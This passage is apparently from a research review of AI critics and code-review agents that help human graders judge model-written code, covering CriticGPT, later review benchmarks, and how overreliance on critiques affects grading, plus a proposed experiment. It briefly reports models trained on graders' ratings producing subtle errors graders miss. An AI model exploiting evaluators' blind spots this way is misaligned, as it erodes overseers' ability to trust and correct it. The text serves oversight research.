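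An appendix describes a more direct experiment. The team collected pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. Some also received a critique of each solution, but the critiques helped very little, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. They had to sample the model many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but they sampled only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. Contractors in this test could not run code, unlike those who wrote critiques. The result does not rule out a benefit on ordinary tasks or from a better critic, but it is the study's only measurement of verdicts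 against a known right answer.

The two sets of bugs in the main experiments also differ from the errors that Wen and colleagues studied. A model trained on graders' ratings produces errors that graders have tended to miss, whereas CriticGPT's natural bugs were ones a grader had caught. Wen and colleagues similarly point out that most research on aids for graders has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

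### Critics and review agents since 2024

#### From grading aid to code reviewer

OpenAI's later paper *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built for developers instead of graders. According to the paper, CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and did not suit practical use. The new reviewer can read the whole project and run code. With those abilities, a GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than it did when it saw only the changed lines.

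The team chose to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, on the grounds that developers ignore a noisy tool. They estimate the value of a comment as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose, using invented figures, that a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10 through distraction and lost trust. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct then saves the developer an average of 15 minutes (30 − 10 − 5). One with a 20% chance loses an average of 6 minutes (12 − 10 − 8), so the tool should leave it out.

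Trębacz and colleagues prefer the opposite balance for automatic checks used in training, catching as many mistakes as possible and accepting some false alarms. Wen and colleagues' experiment illustrates why, because its checks rewarded programs with undetected faults. But too many false alarms can also do harm, for example by teaching a model to write overcautious code. The right balance for a critic that helps human graders remains an open question, because graders have limited time to deal with false alarms and the bugs they miss enter the training data.

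Developers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and after 53% of those on human-written changes. Like the resolution rates at Beko, these figures do not measure how many comments were right. In a separate test, the reviewer found fewer known issues in Codex's code than in human code, and the gap widened when the reviewer had less computing power. The reviewer and Codex use the same model, so they might miss the same problems. However, the test included only issues that people had already identified, and the two sets of issues may have differed in difficulty.

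The team calls overreliance a serious risk because developers could treat a review without comments as a guarantee. They also report that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes later, but they give no figures and had no comparison group.

#### How many bugs review agents find

Yang and colleagues provide the most recent measurements, from October 2026. They built a benchmark from 1,000 changes in 98 public projects. Each change contained a bug that developers later confirmed. Reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge, and the rest were found afterwards. A panel of three models checked whether the known bug appeared among an agent's five most important comments.

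| Model behind the agent | Bugs caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |

The bugs found after merging are more relevant here because they had passed whatever human review the change received. The better agent found nearly two thirds of them. Performance dropped by as much as 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large private projects, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the surrounding system.

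The paper also estimates that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. That figure comes from adding up separate results:

combined share = 50% caught by people + 50% × 64.2% caught by the agent = 82.1%

The calculation assumes that people using the agent still catch everything they caught without it. If they only confirmed its comments, the share would be 71.9%. Independent human checking accounts for the ten-percentage-point difference, and the benchmark cannot measure whether people would keep doing it.

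When agents missed a bug, they had usually opened the faulty file but failed to diagnose the problem. They opened the file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model endorsed a faulty condition because it was presented as working in both the code comment and the author's description. A grader relying on such a critique would get no warning that the code's explanation was wrong.

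The benchmark measures only how many known bugs agents find. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, and the benchmark doesn't check whether the comments that don't match a known bug are right. A critic could score well while giving graders several false claims to sort through.

#### Critiques without proof

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms, with models as graders. Each model had to accept or reject a coding agent's change, or answer "uncertain". Of 154 changes by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 101 were wrong, most often because something was missing. One change to the web framework Django was supposed to reject any value other than True or False, but it tested whether the value was "in (True, False)". Python treats 1 as equal to True, so 1 still got through.

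When a small model with 8 billion parameters saw only the changed code, it accepted all nine such omissions in a first set of 32 changes. The team then gave the reviewing models an organised summary that nobody had checked, including a list of work that might be missing. The summary made them catch more wrong changes but also reject more correct ones. GPT-4.1, for example, caught 10 of the 11 wrong changes in the same set but rejected 18 of the 21 correct ones.

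Giving the models the results of the project's official tests removed this link. On the other 122 changes, five of six models caught more wrong changes while rejecting fewer correct ones, and two made no mistakes. Those tests already show whether a change is correct, so this result is an upper limit. With automatically generated checks instead, the system caught 76% of the wrong GPT-5.4 changes but still rejected 66% of the correct ones.

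These results are about models, and people may weigh an unproven claim differently, but they show why researchers need to test critiques on correct code as well as faulty code.

*CRJudgeBench* (2026) includes invalid code review comments made by altering valid ones, for instance by reversing a claim or attaching it to the wrong line. Experts confirmed that each altered comment was wrong. The benchmark tests models as judges, but researchers could show the same kind of comment to human graders and count how many the graders believe.

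#### Critics that bypass graders

Some newer critics don't advise humans. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critic models to guide coding agents. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic partly on what later happened to code, such as whether it survived in the project, and finds this more informative than whether a pull request was merged. Its scores can help select training data.

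Labels based on such outcomes don't rely on a grader's ten-minute judgment, but they still depend on what people notice. A fault without symptoms, like the missing identity check in the observed coding sessions, can survive as long as correct code does, and the critic would then learn to score the faulty code as good.

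## Whether the programming findings carry over to critique-assisted grading

The most important outcome in critique-assisted grading is the graders' false positive rate, meaning how often they approve faulty programs. Exact figures from studies of developers using AI assistants will not carry over to graders who see critiques of model-written code, because those figures already differ widely between programming experiments. A pattern of behaviour might carry over, however. Some of the programming studies suggest that people who start from AI output look less closely at whatever the AI overlooked. If graders do the same, they will be more likely to approve a faulty program after reading a critique that misses the bug than after reading no critique.

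Published work mostly assumes that the programming findings carry over. Wen and colleagues write that human evaluators rely on shortcuts and overlook subtle errors, and cite the Stanford experiment in support, although its participants wrote programs and did not grade other people's. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, argue that helping people supervise AI is fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction, so researchers should apply that field's findings on reliance. McAleese and colleagues are more cautious because they fear that a critic could bias the grades. No paper appears to compare the two settings by varying one difference at a time.

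### How grading differs from programming

#### Author or judge

Experiments on writing code probably overstate how readily graders approve faults, because a developer needs working code and can finish the job by accepting a suggestion, while a grader doesn't gain a program by approving one. Graders may find faults harder to notice, though, because they see the problem and the answer together, whereas developers learn what the code has to do by writing part of it.

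Code reviewers judge work, as graders do, so the experiments on AI-written reviews avoid most of this difference. But reviewers also have to consider their colleagues. One person interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* liked being able to tell an author that "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me". Graders have no author to offend, so they have one less reason to be lenient.

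#### Code to accept or faults to check

Accepting wrong code from an assistant puts a fault in the program. Believing a wrong critique can lead a grader either to reject a correct program over an invented bug or to approve a faulty one because the critique missed a real bug. The false positive rate measures only how often graders approve faulty programs, so researchers also need to count the correct programs that graders reject.

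#### Silence

When a critic finds nothing, a grader may take that as approval. A developer at Beko feared that reviewers would treat the company's review bot this way. Code assistants seldom cause this problem because they nearly always return something to inspect. This difference increases the risk of overreliance in grading.

How much a grader should be reassured when a critic finds no problems depends on the critic. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django. The models could read the whole project and run code, and each reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. All the changes had passed a benchmark's own tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels marked 55 of them as wrong. Two of the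 three researchers work for a company that makes software for running coding agents.

Every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Across all nine combinations, the models accepted wrong changes in 290 of 495 reviews (59%) and correct ones in 288 of 315 (91%). If half of the incoming changes were correct, an acceptance would raise the chance that a change is correct only from 50% to 61%:

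P(correct given accepted) = (0.5 × 0.91) ÷ (0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.61

A grader who treated the acceptance as a guarantee would be badly overconfident. The calculation is somewhat unfair to the models, since these changes had already passed one set of tests and were harder to judge than ordinary code. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may also have checked for more than the task required.

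#### Pay, time and training

Wen and colleagues paid graders $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for answering "unsure". A grader who guessed with full confidence would earn $5 on average. The scheme rewards accuracy without favouring approval or rejection, whereas most of the programming experiments did not pay developers for accuracy. Bonuses like these should reduce overreliance, but they are hard to use in ordinary grading because a company that already knew the right verdict would have little reason to pay a grader for it. The company can check a sample of each grader's work instead. At OpenAI, a more experienced person reviewed a median of 14% of each contractor's critique comparisons.

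Even among graders, the time spent per program varies widely, from ten minutes in Wen and colleagues' study to about 50 for OpenAI's contractors. Short time limits probably increase overreliance in both graders and developers.

Graders also repeat the same kind of judgement for weeks, and practice changes how much a critique helps them. Jain and colleagues asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. People working without AI help improved from 75.1% accuracy in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, the form of AI help that had worked best no longer made a significant difference, and the version that showed the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people significantly less accurate. A single-session experiment with developers would miss such a change. The people in this study were not checking code, so graders might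 improve more slowly.

#### Snippets or whole projects

The code in CriticGPT's training data averaged roughly 300 to 400 tokens per answer, short enough for a grader to read and run all of it without opening another file. A reviewer of a real pull request often has to know how other parts of the project behave, so graders of short programs should depend less on the AI than reviewers do. That advantage disappears once graders judge the work of coding agents that edit many files, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their short examples do not represent such agents.

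#### One bad program or a consistent labelling error

Because grades become training data, the harm from one grader's mistake depends on whether other graders make the same one. Suppose a model writes several versions of a profile page, and only some of them check who is making a request. If graders approve the versions with the check 90% of the time and those without it 30% of the time, training favours the check. If every grader reads a critique that doesn't mention the check, they might approve both kinds 90% of the time. Training would then no longer favour the check, and collecting more grades would not fix this.

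Companies can reduce the effect of individual errors by asking several people to grade each program. If three graders each independently approve a wrong program 30% of the time, the majority approves it 22% of the time. If all three follow the same critique and err together, the majority still approves it 30% of the time.

It is unclear how often a shared critique leads people to make the same mistakes. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are only an illustration. Jain and colleagues have better evidence that AI assistance need not have this effect. Among people who saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its conclusions, taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, which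 would not happen if they all made the same mistakes.

This difference does not change how a single grader behaves. It makes the same amount of overreliance more costly in grading than in programming.

### The case that the findings carry over

The programming study closest to critique-assisted grading is the AI review experiment by Tufano and colleagues. Its assisted reviewers, like OpenAI's assisted contractors, started from a model's list of problems and had to read unfamiliar code, check the model's claims about it, and decide whether to keep looking. The reviewers found no more of the seeded issues than people without a list, and the contractors rarely added a comment of their own.

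Neither result proves that people searched less, but research on mammograms supports the idea. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas of an X-ray for the person reading it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* suggests that a mark causes people to search that area first and the rest of the image less, which leads to misses when the mark is in the wrong place. In one of its experiments, people were also more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the image had an incorrect mark. So a bad cue may affect how people judge a fault as well as how they search for it. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites earlier research which found that both missed cancers and false alarms increase when the detection system fails.

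The strongest evidence about graders comes from Jain and colleagues, because their participants judged model output. The table covers sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts on these sentences were right about 60% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
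| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

When the AI was wrong, its reasoning and verdict together led people to judgements they would otherwise have avoided. Based on the programming studies, we would expect the same pattern in graders. This also suggests that a critique would be safer if it gave an input that makes the program fail, which the grader can run, rather than a paragraph claiming that the program would fail. The input is the nearest programming equivalent of a quotation, and the paragraph is the equivalent of the AI's reasoning.

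If the findings carry over, graders with a critique will approve more of the programs whose bugs the critic missed than graders without one.

### The case that they do not

A code suggestion looks like a finished answer, which encourages programmers to accept it, whereas a critique gives graders reasons to reject a program and should make them more suspicious of all of it. At its usual setting, CriticGPT commented on an average of four passages per answer, so graders usually see some complaint even when it misses the real bug. That complaint may lead them to look harder or reject the program.

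People also discard many AI comments, as OpenAI's contractors did and as Zhong and colleagues found among open-source developers. In Cihan and colleagues' survey at Beko, one respondent complained that "sometimes the mistakes it thinks it finds are not mistakes at all". Graders with this attitude would probably not trust the critic about the parts of the program it did not mention.

The fact-checking result may not apply to critics either, because the AI in that study gave a verdict, while a critic only lists faults and leaves the verdict to the grader. Even there, showing the verdict without reasoning or a confidence score did not make people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong.

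On this view, graders who see a critique will approve fewer wrong programs than graders who don't, even when the critic missed the bug. The harm will be that graders with a critique reject more correct programs.

The evidence that people discard comments covers only faults that the critic reported, so it is weaker than it looks. A grader can check four comments carefully, reject three, and never think of a fifth problem that the critic didn't mention. The idea that criticism makes people suspicious is more relevant, but nobody appears to have tested it with graders of code. An empty critique could reassure graders and a long list of complaints could make them suspicious, so an experiment should record which kind of critique each grader saw.

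### The closest existing studies

| Study | Material | Person alone | AI alone | AI output first | Own verdict first | Verdicts scored against a known answer | Results split by whether the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | Small programs | Yes | Yes, issues found | Yes | No | No verdicts | No |
| McAleese and colleagues, test on competition problems | Pairs of programs | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
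| Jain and colleagues | Factual sentences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Changes to Django | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not applicable |

Jain and colleagues' study has the closest design, but it does not use code. The OpenAI test used code, but its contractors could not run it. None of the four studies asked people for their own verdict before showing them the AI's, although Tufano and colleagues recommend that order.

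### An experiment that would decide

The experiment needs model-written programs with known natural bugs, including ones that graders tend to miss. The changes used by Shen and colleagues are suitable because stricter tests found the faults without relying on graders to notice them. By their count, these tests reject 2,682 of 14,446 agent-written changes that passed the benchmark's original tests.

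Those labels need checking before use. Shen and colleagues changed 11 of their 90 labels when they rechecked them. A programmer should confirm each bug with an input that makes the code break a stated requirement. The tasks should also be newer than the critic's training data, since Claude Opus 5.5 tended to accept wrong changes when it could recall the official fix. The sample must also include correct programs.

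The team would generate one critique per program and use it throughout. It would then compare four arms:

- **Person alone.** The grader reads the program, runs it if they wish, and approves or rejects it.
- **Critic alone.** The critic gives the verdict and no person takes part.
- **Critique first.** The grader reads the critique along with the program, then decides.
- **Own verdict first.** The grader records a verdict, reads the critique, and may change their mind.

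The last arm records each grader's verdict both before and after the critique. People who know that help is coming may make less effort, and comparing their initial verdicts with those in the person-alone arm would show whether they do. The critic-alone arm is cheap, since the 810 reviews that Shen and colleagues analysed cost about $33 in model fees.

#### Separating caught bugs from missed ones

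Before grading starts, two programmers who do not know the hypotheses should decide whether each critique names the program's known bug. The team can then score the bugs the critic caught separately from those it missed. The invented figures below show why this matters. They give the share of wrong programs that graders approve, assuming the critic catches half of the bugs.

| | Critic caught the bug | Critic missed the bug | All wrong programs |
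|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Critique first, if the programming findings carry over | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Critique first, if a critique mainly makes graders suspicious | 30% | 50% | 40% |

Approvals of programs with bugs the critique missed distinguish the two cases, because they rise in one and fall in the other, while the overall rate falls from 50% to 40% in both. If the programming findings carry over, the rise in approvals should also shrink or disappear when graders give their own verdict before seeing the critique, because they finish their search before the critique can narrow it.

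Graders who approve more code with missed bugs could still produce better training data overall, as the second row shows. That would depend on how training responds to errors that many graders share, which this experiment would not measure.

#### How many judgements it needs

Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 385 judgements per arm, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect of that size:

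n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Detecting a five-point fall, from 50% to 45%, would take about 1,560 judgements. If the team cares about the comparison on missed bugs, all 385 judgements must concern them, and caught bugs and correct programs would need more.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but a lenient grader is lenient again and again. To allow for this, researchers multiply the sample by

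1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of judgements of this kind that each person makes, and ρ measures how similar one person's judgements are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that each person judges ten programs with missed bugs.

| ρ | Multiply by | Judgements per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 385 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 559 | 56 |
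| 0.15 | 2.35 | 905 | 91 |

A small pilot study could estimate ρ. Judgements of the same program also tend to be similar, so the team should use many programs instead of showing everyone the same thirty.

With ρ at 0.05, the three arms that involve people need 168 graders. If each also judged ten programs with caught bugs and ten correct ones, they would make 5,040 judgements in total. That would take 840 hours at ten minutes per judgement, or about 3,500 hours at the 42 minutes an unaided review took in the AI review experiment.

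Jain and colleagues recruited a similar number of people, about 72 for each of ten conditions, but their participants rated around 14 sentences an hour and did not need to know how to program. The value of AI help changed as those participants gained practice, so the graders should also return for another round some weeks later. This would cost more, but without it the result would apply only to beginners.
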